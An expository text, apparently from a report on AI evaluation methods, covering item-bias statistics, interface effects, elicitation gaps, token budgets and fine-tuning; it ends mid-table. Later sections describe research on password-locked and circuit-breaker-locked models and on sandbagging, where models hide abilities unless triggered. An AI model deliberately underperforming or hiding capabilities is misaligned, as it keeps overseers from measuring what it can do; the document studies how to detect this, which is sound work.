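A flagged item works differently for two groups with similar total scores, but the statistics don't show why. Often the item draws on a second skill in which the groups differ, and the test may be meant to cover that skill. On a Czech admissions test for medical school, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Content experts thought this was because Czech women spend more time with children. They kept the question, since doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

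Maeda and Lu looked for causes on a much larger scale, using DIF statistics for 42,180 English and mathematics items from American state tests. The statistics covered eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys or pupils with and without disabilities. They trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text, then used a second method to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. The model explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair of groups.

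Some of the influential words, such as "a" and "two", looked like noise. Many others, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation", came from the subject being tested. Maeda and Lu concluded that much of the DIF reflected subtopics the test was meant to include, rather than irrelevant content that testers should remove. Words that favoured girls, for example, tended to come from writing items. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, the boys must be doing better on the other items. The analysis flags the writing items only because there are fewer of them.

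Maeda and Lu warn that this evidence shows which words are associated with DIF, not what causes it. They also did not give their model the reading passages that accompanied 37% of the items. But their explanation is consistent with a common complaint that experts who review flagged items often can't find anything wrong with them. In an older study of a 78-question science test, experts flagged one question as possibly biased, while the statistical analysis flagged nine others.

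In a hacking test, the analysis might flag exercises on compiled programs because the debugger is clumsy, or because the models in one group know less about compiled programs. An accommodation experiment with a simpler debugger could distinguish these two causes.

### Accommodated tests in the US national assessment

Researchers have also applied DIF analysis to a change in how pupils take a test. In 1996 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, began to allow accommodations such as extra time. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Increasing the Participation of Special Needs Students in NAEP* (2000) reports how this affected individual items. In each grade and subject, all accommodated pupils took the same booklet, and the researchers compared them with pupils who took that booklet under standard conditions and had similar scores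 on it. As a benchmark, they used the share of items flagged for moderate or large DIF in the assessment's routine comparison of Black and White pupils.

| Subject and grade | Items flagged, accommodated vs standard (%) | Items flagged, Black vs White pupils (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science, grade 4 | 37 | 10 |
| Science, grade 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Science, grade 12 | 28 | 13 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 22 | 21 |
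| Mathematics, grade 8 | 19 | 18 |
| Mathematics, grade 12 | 14 | 15 |

Accommodated tests produced an unusual amount of DIF only in grade 4 and grade 12 science. In grade 4, all ten flagged items were harder for the accommodated pupils. Five had large DIF, and four of those were written-answer questions with partial credit. The National Research Council's *Reporting Test Results for Students with Disabilities and English-Language Learners* (2002) mentions only the two high figures from science, which makes the problem sound more general than it was.

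The researchers suggested that mathematics did better than science because pupils could use a Spanish-English booklet in mathematics but not in science. They called this a conjecture, and it can't fully explain the difference, because mathematics also showed no excess in grade 12, where there was no bilingual booklet. They also noted that science had more written answers and included questions based on hands-on experiments. The data were too limited to settle the matter, since some grade 12 items had only about 50 accommodated pupils, and the accommodated group combined pupils with different disabilities and pupils learning English, who received several kinds of help.

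The matching score came from the same booklet as the items, so the study could not have detected an effect that was equal on all of them. The results would have looked the same if extra time had raised accommodated pupils' chances on every mathematics question, or if their disabilities had still lowered those chances throughout. The mathematics figures are good evidence that few individual questions were unusually hard or easy for accommodated pupils, but they don't show whether those pupils' overall scores were too high or too low.

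## Differential item functioning in tests of AI models

Researchers have begun to run DIF analysis on AI models, but most compare different kinds of test-taker, such as people and chatbots, or models from two developers. These groups differ in skill and training as well as in how well they handle the interface, and any of these differences could explain why an item is flagged.

### Questions that chatbots miss and students answer

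*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six chatbots on two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF 20 times, asked for a list of final answers, and counted skipped and invalid answers as wrong.

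For each question, the researchers matched test-takers on the number of other questions they got right, and left out people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged ten on each test. For all 20 of these, the paper's two results tables list opposite groups as favoured. The Mantel-Haenszel table is probably mislabelled. It lists chemistry question 6 as favouring chatbots, although 92% of students and only 48% of chatbot runs got it right, and the two groups' average scores were similar (71% and 76%).

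As a negative control, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test, so any flag was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure produced false alarms on many questions, at rates of up to 10%. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam, but it flagged chemistry questions 5, 9 and 10 in 16% to 22% of runs. Success on those three questions barely correlated with success on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression, applied only to questions with a correlation of at least 0.20.

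The control probably understates the risk of false alarms, because people in a random sample answer independently, whereas the 120 chatbot runs came from only six models. If a model misreads a diagram in all 20 of its runs, the analysis counts 20 separate failures. A control group more like the chatbot group would contain six people, each copied 20 times with small variations.

Two chemistry experts then reviewed the questions that logistic regression had flagged. They knew which group each question favoured.

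| Question | Students correct (%) | Chatbots correct (%) | Experts' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56 | 87 | Chatbots avoided the misconception that sodium chloride is made of atoms rather than ions |
| 16 | 43 | 92 | Chatbots kept track of moles, volume and concentration over several steps |
| 17 | 48 | 98 | Chatbots applied conservation of mass to the whole system, not only the metal |
| 19 | 37 | 80 | Chatbots assigned oxidation states by rule |
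| 6 and 7 | 92 and 97 | 48 and 67 | The questions require reading incomplete diagrams or matching labels to them |
| 14 | 83 | 46 | The question combines subtle wording with a long calculation |
| 15 | 78 | 37 | The wording only implies that a rule about gas volumes applies |

The experts concluded that the chatbots did well where formal rules determine the answer, and that students had the advantage with pictures, subtle wording and long calculations. Question 16 doesn't fit this account, because it also has several steps and chatbots did much better on it than students. The experts did not discuss question 22, which 66% of students got right and chatbots got right in 24% of runs. They also did not compare the flagged questions with the others, so it is unknown whether diagrams and subtle wording were less common in the unflagged questions.

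Questions 6 and 7 are the most likely cases of interface failure. The chatbots may have misunderstood the chemistry of solutions, or they may have understood it and misread the pictures in the PDF. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by describing the diagrams in words and asking the questions again. DIF analysis narrowed the 22 questions down to a few worth testing this way.

### A second ability that looks like a biased item

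Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench measures willingness rather than capability, but the statistical problem is the same in a capability test. The audit used public results for 81 models on 398 items, and its comparison between developers covered 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by their estimated overall tendency to refuse, then applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure within the bands. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without differential item functioning and flagged only items whose statistic exceeded the largest statistic in 95% of the simulations.

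The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 13 items, and a logistic check flagged 17. HarmBench mixes 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models on their score for the same type of request, one Mantel-Haenszel flag and two logistic flags remained. When they used separate scores for seven subject areas, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged two items and the logistic check flagged five, nearly all in cybercrime.

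An invented example shows how a mixed score can lead an analyst to flag sound items. Suppose one developer's models each refuse 80% of 300 dangerous requests and 40% of 100 copyright requests, while another developer's models each refuse 70% of both sets. Every model refuses 280 requests in total, so the analyst treats them all as equally strict. Every copyright item then looks 30 points harder for the first developer's models, and every dangerous request looks 10 points easier. These differences arise because the total combines two abilities that the developers' models have in different proportions, not because any item is faulty.

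HarmBench probably combines several abilities. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Copyright scores correlated at only 0.45 with scores on direct requests, while scores on direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.79. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same problem across eight safety benchmarks, where a single factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and three explained 77%.

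Matching on a narrower score can also hide a real fault. If the evaluator matches runs on their debugger exercises alone, a clumsy debugger affects every item in the matching score, and the flags disappear. Stewart and colleagues likewise warn that their narrower scores come from the items under test and may already reflect real differences between developers. When a cluster of flags disappears this way, the evaluator still has to find out whether the cluster reflects a second target skill or an access skill.

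The audit also compared closed models with open ones and found no DIF under any of the scores, although closed models averaged 0.78 and open models 0.51. A handicap that affected open models equally on every item could have produced the same result.

### Differences that replicate without an explanation

DIF between model families can be consistent even when its cause is unknown. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two groups. Using the first group's models, they measured how much each item favoured some families over others after adjusting for the models' general patterns of strengths and weaknesses. They then selected the half of the items with the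 least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same, and scored the second group's models on those items.

Zheng and Yang then looked at pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point. They counted how often the two models swapped order on the low-DIF items, and compared this with how often they did so on 1,000 random selections of items with the same length and mix.

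| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items (%) | Reversed on random items, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8 | 34.7 |

On the first four benchmarks, removing the high-DIF items reversed the order of far more pairs of models than removing random items did. On WinoGrande, it made no difference. The overall rankings barely changed, and no family gained on every benchmark. On the same four benchmarks, near-tied pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often after removing high-DIF items than after removing random ones, so differences between families account for only part of the effect.

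The DIF was partly consistent across models. Items in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the models were also in the top fifth in the other half 31.5% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Zheng and Yang had two AI annotators label 250 of these high-DIF items and 250 similar items without high DIF, but found no content feature that reliably distinguished the two groups. The largest difference was for content about space or time, at 9.6 points according to one annotator and 0.8 according to the other. Nobody checked the annotators against human experts, and a more specific feature could still explain the DIF.

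The study did not vary the interface, so it can't show whether any model family had trouble with it. But its results do weaken a finding of inability based on a narrow margin. A developer might clear Model X because it scored one point below a reference model from another family, when a different but equally reasonable choice of exercises might have reversed their order.

### The same models on two versions of a test

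In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) grouped results by the language of the test instead of by the type of model. They gave 102 models a set of 250 mathematics word problems (MGSM) in 11 languages, and 103 models a 400-question version of MMLU in seven. They compared each item's difficulty in each language with its difficulty in English. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.

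On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items were flagged for differential item functioning. The MMLU average is considerably higher because of Swahili, which had a rate of 69.1%. The other five languages averaged 24.3%, ranging from 21.0% for Spanish to 26.6% for Japanese. Across both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer on a flagged item shifted by about 38 points. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the strongest models may perform much better in these languages.

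Language resembles an interface in this study because the same models answered the same questions in different forms, but a translation can also change the question. A mistranslated problem may have a different answer, and a cultural reference may be obscure in one language. A flag doesn't show whether the translation is faulty or a model is weak in Swahili. The anchors also remove any loss common to all the items, so the 69.1% describes how unevenly Swahili affected the questions, not how much it lowered scores. Comparing each model's accuracy in the two languages would measure the overall loss.

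Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying an interface in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They gave 18 open models 2,399 multiple-choice questions and compared ways of showing and scoring the options. One format took the model's answer to be the option whose full text it gave the highest probability. Another used only the probabilities of the labels, such as "(A)" and "(B)". With the same prompt, switching from text to labels made the pattern of right and wrong answers depend more on which option was correct.

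The researchers then tried to correct the label-based results statistically, by estimating each model's advantage on questions with a given correct label and leaving it out of the score. For 17 of the models, this lowered the rank correlation with the results from scoring the text of unlabelled options from 0.98 to 0.88. Scoring the text is not necessarily the better measure of ability, but the result shows that a statistical correction may not recover what a model would score in another format, so the evaluator has to run the model in that format to find out.

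A simple table of results sometimes exposes the problem. In a larger set of leaderboard data, Luo and colleagues found a model that got all 122 questions right on one task when the answer was "Yes", and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another model did the opposite. Their scores of 49% and 51%, which look like weak reasoning, are what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

### Few models, and many of them related

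The HarmBench audit compared developers using 32 models, while school testers often have thousands of pupils. Even if every model had a 50% chance of passing an item, which gives the most precise estimate, a simple comparison of 21 models with 11 would have a margin of error of about ±3.4 on the delta scale, where 1.5 already counts as large. With so few models, a lack of flagged items is weak evidence that the items work equally well for both groups.

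Estimates of how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones are also unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated sharpness using one half of the models. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness on one benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that statisticians developed the usual estimates for the conditions of human testing, which AI benchmark data often don't meet.

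Collecting more models helps less than it seems to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from very few pre-trained models. Models that share an ancestor tend to share its mistakes. A standard formula converts *n* related results, in clusters of *m*, to the equivalent number of independent ones:

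effective sample = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ were 0.5 for the chatbots in Zeinfeld and colleagues' study, their 120 runs would carry about as much information as 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 11 independent test-takers. Zheng and Yang's precautions set a good example for other studies. They allowed each uploader at most five models per family, and they tested each selection of items only on models from uploaders whose models had not been used to make that selection. They also repeated the analysis without models whose names suggested they were adapted from other models, and still found excess reversals on the same four benchmarks.

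### Human norms may not transfer

Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people and models with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each response. Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the set of responses, ξ the trait, g the group, and F the distribution of responses. Once the trait is known, knowing the group should add nothing. DIF is a failure of this condition on a particular item.

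The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. People who agree that they are outgoing usually disagree that they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which average scores on such opposed statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, explained 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in the models'. The usual check for consistency can miss this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study of three models whose answers could pass that check even though they did not fit the five-trait structure the questionnaire assumes.

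Some items written for people transfer to models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a model answered a 60-item personality questionnaire in place of particular people. The researchers dropped nine items before making this comparison. When the model had only the people's demographic details, 36 of the remaining 51 items were related to the underlying traits much as they were in people, and 15 were not.

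Personality questionnaires have no correct answers, so these results don't show that human norms fail in a hacking test. But the chemistry results show a similar problem in a test of knowledge. Chatbots often missed questions that nearly all students got right, and did well on some that most students got wrong. A safety case might set its threshold at a human apprentice's score, but a model with the same score may have quite different strengths. And if a model fails an exercise people find easy, an evaluator can't assume it would also fail the ones they find hard.

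Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training a model on law raises its total far more than equally effective training on chemistry would. A reference model that did well because of such training would be a poor standard for judging Model X.

### Grouping runs by interface

To look for interface failure, the evaluator can compare runs of the same models through two interfaces. This turns the accommodation experiment into a DIF analysis, and would work as follows:

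1. The evaluator builds a second interface without the suspected faults. Before seeing any results, the evaluator also marks which exercises the faults could affect, such as those with long output or a debugger.
2. Model X and several models from other developers attempt every exercise repeatedly through both interfaces, in random order, with the same budgets and grader.
3. The evaluator compares each model with itself and estimates how much the original interface lowers its success overall and on each exercise.
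4. As a negative control, the evaluator randomly divides the runs from one interface into two groups and repeats the analysis. Few exercises should show a difference.

A simple equation for the results is

log odds of success = θₘ − bᵢ − G(cₘ + δᵢ)

where θₘ is the ability of model *m*, bᵢ is the difficulty of exercise *i*, and G is 1 for the original interface and 0 for the new one. The loss that the original interface causes model *m* on a typical exercise is cₘ. The extra loss on exercise *i* is δᵢ, which averages zero over all the exercises. Suppose Model X solves an exercise half the time through the new interface. If cₘ is 1, its success rate through the original falls to 27%. If δᵢ is also 1, it falls to 12%.

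Each model uses both interfaces, so its runs through the new one provide a separate estimate of θₘ and let the evaluator measure cₘ. A large cₘ for Model X alone suggests that its low score is partly due to the interface. Large values of δᵢ on the debugger exercises suggest that the way the interface handles the debugger needs repair.

The design still can't detect a fault that both interfaces share, such as an unreliable practice server. As with any accommodation, the evaluator also has to check that the new interface doesn't reveal part of the solution.

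The evaluator needs a separate record of every run, not only total scores. Each record should give the versions of the model and interface, the settings, the result, and any refusal, error or limit reached. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such detail, partly because it can show whether a benchmark measures formatting artifacts instead of the intended capability. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository, already collects results for individual questions. Existing records could suggest which exercises to examine, but if each team chose its own models and scaffolds, the comparison would mix the effects of model and scaffold.

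The number of runs needed depends on how much precision the evaluator wants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in one model's success rate from 65% to 35% on one exercise, the evaluator needs about 40 runs through each interface, and more if they test 100 exercises and correct for multiple comparisons. Grouping exercises reduces the runs needed for each one. With 15 debugger exercises and ten runs of each, Model X would make 150 attempts through each interface, and the margin of error for the difference in its success rate on those exercises would be at most about 11 percentage points. That margin covers only the randomness between runs, so the evaluator would need more exercises to draw conclusions about debugger exercises in general and more models to draw conclusions about models in general.

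No published dangerous capability evaluation appears to have used this design. The comparisons of languages and answer formats come closest, but both used general benchmarks. A government institute could do the work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could have collected the data by repeating the 6,390 attempts in its transcript study with a second scaffold.

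## Measuring the elicitation gap

An accommodation experiment tests one suspected barrier. A developer also has to know how much higher the score would go if skilled people worked hard to raise it. That difference is the elicitation gap:

gap = (score with the best possible elicitation) − (measured score)

Nobody can observe the first term, because nobody can try every prompt, scaffold and training run. Evaluators can only add effort and record the gain. If a new scaffold takes Model X from 20 exercises to 45, the original gap was at least 25, unless luck explains some of the gain, but the result doesn't show how much remains above 45. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that some further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much effort is enough. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines have a more modest target, the score that someone could reach with "plausible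 amounts of post-training enhancement".

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since five points may be a large gain on one and a small gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Suppose a model that cost C units of compute to train scores *p*, and an enhancement raises its score to *p*\*. If a model without the enhancement would need C′ units to reach *p*\*, then

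compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers and ran no experiments, so the individual figures are rough. The gains also depend on the test. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests.

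In an early direct measurement, METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The raw model succeeded 5% of the time. After further training by OpenAI, it succeeded 30% of the time in the same basic scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, a gain small enough that it could have been due to chance. METR saw some evidence that a model competently trained as an agent is hard to improve dramatically, though it had tried only a few techniques.

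### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A better prompt can clear up an ambiguous instruction or get the model to plan before it acts, but it can't restore output that the scaffold cuts off. A prompt goes too far if it supplies the skill being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider it reasonable elicitation to ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

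Changes to tools and scaffolds can remove more barriers. The best-known case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. Its developers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 exercises from the set. Later that year, EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues then reported solving 81 of 85 (95%) with ordinary techniques in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

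The rise from 29% to 95% isn't one model's elicitation gap, because the teams used different models and left out different exercises. Turtayev and colleagues' own results allow a fairer comparison. In a scaffold like the original, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 exercises when it had ten attempts at each. In the improved scaffold it solved 79 with only five attempts. (The 81 came from letting a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan.)

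The original scaffold had shown the model only its last five commands, cut their output to 500 characters and stopped after ten turns. Agents often found the hidden string but ran out of turns before submitting it. The new scaffold kept the whole history, allowed 30 turns and more output, included common hacking programs, enforced a valid output format, and had the model write down its reasoning before each command. When the researchers removed these improvements one at a time, dropping the enforced format caused the largest loss, eight exercises. The improvements evidently overlap, so evaluators who test each one separately can't add up the gains.

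Some of the score may reflect memory, since the agent occasionally guessed answers that belonged to other exercises. When the researchers told it to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. The final agent still solved at least 72 of the other 76. This check would miss exercises where the model remembered the method but not the answer.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

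1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In the original-style scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the exercises at the first attempt. If every exercise had carried the same 30% chance, it would have solved 97% of them within ten attempts. It solved only 50%, so it must have had almost no chance on many exercises, even with retries. Most of those became solvable once the scaffold improved, which suggests that repeated attempts can make up for bad luck but not for a barrier present in every run.

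Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. A hacker knows when a stolen password opens an account, but a novice with ten different recipes for a weapon has no easy way to pick the right one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure credits a run for any correct answer along the way, including one that the model later abandoned.

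### More computation for each task

A larger token budget helps if the model is still making progress when the scaffold stops it. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but newer models can use far more. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of UK AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same amount. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

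Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If Model X succeeds in 5% of runs that cost $10 each, a success costs $200 on average. A working attack at that price would worry most defenders, even though a 5% score looks weak.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, extended the work to seven benchmarks and models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They used one simple scaffold, which summarised earlier steps when a run outgrew the amount of text the model could take in. To check whether a score was still rising at the limit, they compared it with the score at half the limit:

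*g* = [score(limit) − score(limit / 2)] / log₁₀ 2

*g* is the growth in the percentage of exercises solved, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the researchers counted anything below 1 as weak. If Model X has solved 40% of its exercises by 25 million tokens and 43% by 50 million, *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10. That is well above 1, so the test stopped too early. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens. Elsewhere the gains varied widely.

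| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
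| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already generous. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance on software tasks by about 25%.

The token budget matters even more for estimates of how long a task an AI agent can handle. UK AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure seems to be an extrapolation, since UK AISI gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours. The estimate rises with the budget because work that takes a person longer also takes an agent more tokens,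 on both UK AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. An hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Extra tokens don't help a model that is stuck repeating unproductive steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains (2026)* describes one model whose success on Cybench barely improved with a much larger budget. A plot of score against tokens used can help evaluators spot problems. For example, METR (2026) points out that an agent with too few tokens might rush to submit many of its answers just before the limit, which would appear as a sudden jump at the end of the curve.

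### The UK protocol for elicitation experiments

Trying many prompts and scaffolds and reporting the best score can instead overstate a model's capability. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 72 exercises, and Model X has a 20% chance of solving each exercise whichever prompt is used. The best prompt will score about 9 percentage points above the average by luck.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist meant to prevent such mistakes. Researchers first establish a baseline against which to measure any gain. They choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before the expensive runs begin. As in METR's guidelines, they use separate tasks for development and for the final score. The checklist also covers elicitation itself, such as fixing obvious failures and trying the full range of prompting techniques.

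Researchers at the institute report what failed as well as what worked. They say they do this to avoid duplicated effort, but negative results also help readers judge a low score. If a team reports only one successful prompt, readers can't tell how many others it tried.

*NAAIMES's Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models (2026)*, guidance from an international network for AI measurement, builds on the UK protocol and suggests sizes for three separate sets of tasks. Evaluators experiment freely on two to five items, tune their methods on 70–80% of the items, and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. It also recommends recording the settings they discarded. For Model X, this might mean 4 exercises for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. A score near 20% on 24 exercises would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. The guidance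 calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a developer with only 100 exercises would do better to write more or to tune on fewer.

UK AISI also uses elicitation to model particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. One model can therefore have several relevant scores, such as one for what a teenager with a chatbot subscription could get from it and another for what a well-funded criminal group could.

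### Fine-tuning and password-locked models

Fine-tuning can remove refusals, teach an unfamiliar tool syntax and break habits that prompting can't change. It can't fix a practice server that times out, and it needs good worked examples or a reliable way to recognise good answers. Researchers can measure how well it recovers an ability that a model doesn't show only if they already know the model's true ability.

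Greenblatt and colleagues built such models. They trained a strong model to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the known answer. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. A convenient measure of success is

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

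If a password-locked model scores 10% without the password, 40% with it and 34% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 24 of the 30 percentage points that the lock hid, or 80%.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single high-quality example often recovered most of the locked performance. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. When a model was locked on several subjects, fine-tuning on examples from one usually restored performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

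Poor examples worked less well. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own hidden ability, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training favours the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code, if the locked model was right often enough to begin with. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate the very weak Pythia-1B produced too few correct answers for training to reinforce. Prompting with solved examples or simple tricks for getting around refusals did not change the scores, and only prompts that nearly contained the password helped.

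*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added a new type of locked model, built with a technique called circuit-breaking, that resists elicitation better than the earlier type. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types, while steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On code, only fine-tuning unlocked the new type. The two studies seem to disagree about prompting on multiple-choice questions, but Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained their MMLU model to resist prompts with solved examples.

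A method that works on password-locked models may still fail on a model that researchers didn't lock. The locked models had practised good answers during training, which may have made those answers unusually easy to elicit. Roger and Greenblatt, two of the researchers, say their results could overstate or understate how easy it is to elicit good answers from a model that underperforms for innocent reasons. Such a model isn't resisting, so a little training may improve it a lot, but its good answers may also be harder to elicit. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging (2025)* likewise warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

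### Revealing a skill or teaching it

A locked model certainly had the skill before fine-tuning. Nobody knows whether Model X did, so a higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the training revealed a skill it already had or taught it a new one.

Researchers are having the same argument about reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2025)* argues that it adds no reasoning ability, because trained models do better on the first attempt but the original models catch up when both get many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning? (2026)* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them in a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly fixed the answer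 format, which is an interface problem. Longer training also raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading, so some of that gain was probably a real improvement in ability.

The strongest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe (2025)*. On one family of programming puzzles, a model never fully solved any puzzle in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. Zero successes in 128 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2% on any one puzzle, but zero across the whole family is hard to explain if the model already had the skill. *What RL Brings to Reasoning (2026)* describes the question as open. Both sides may be right about different tasks, since a model can be close to one skill and far from another.

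An evaluator who has fine-tuned Model X can look at several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests the skill was there | Suggests training taught it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
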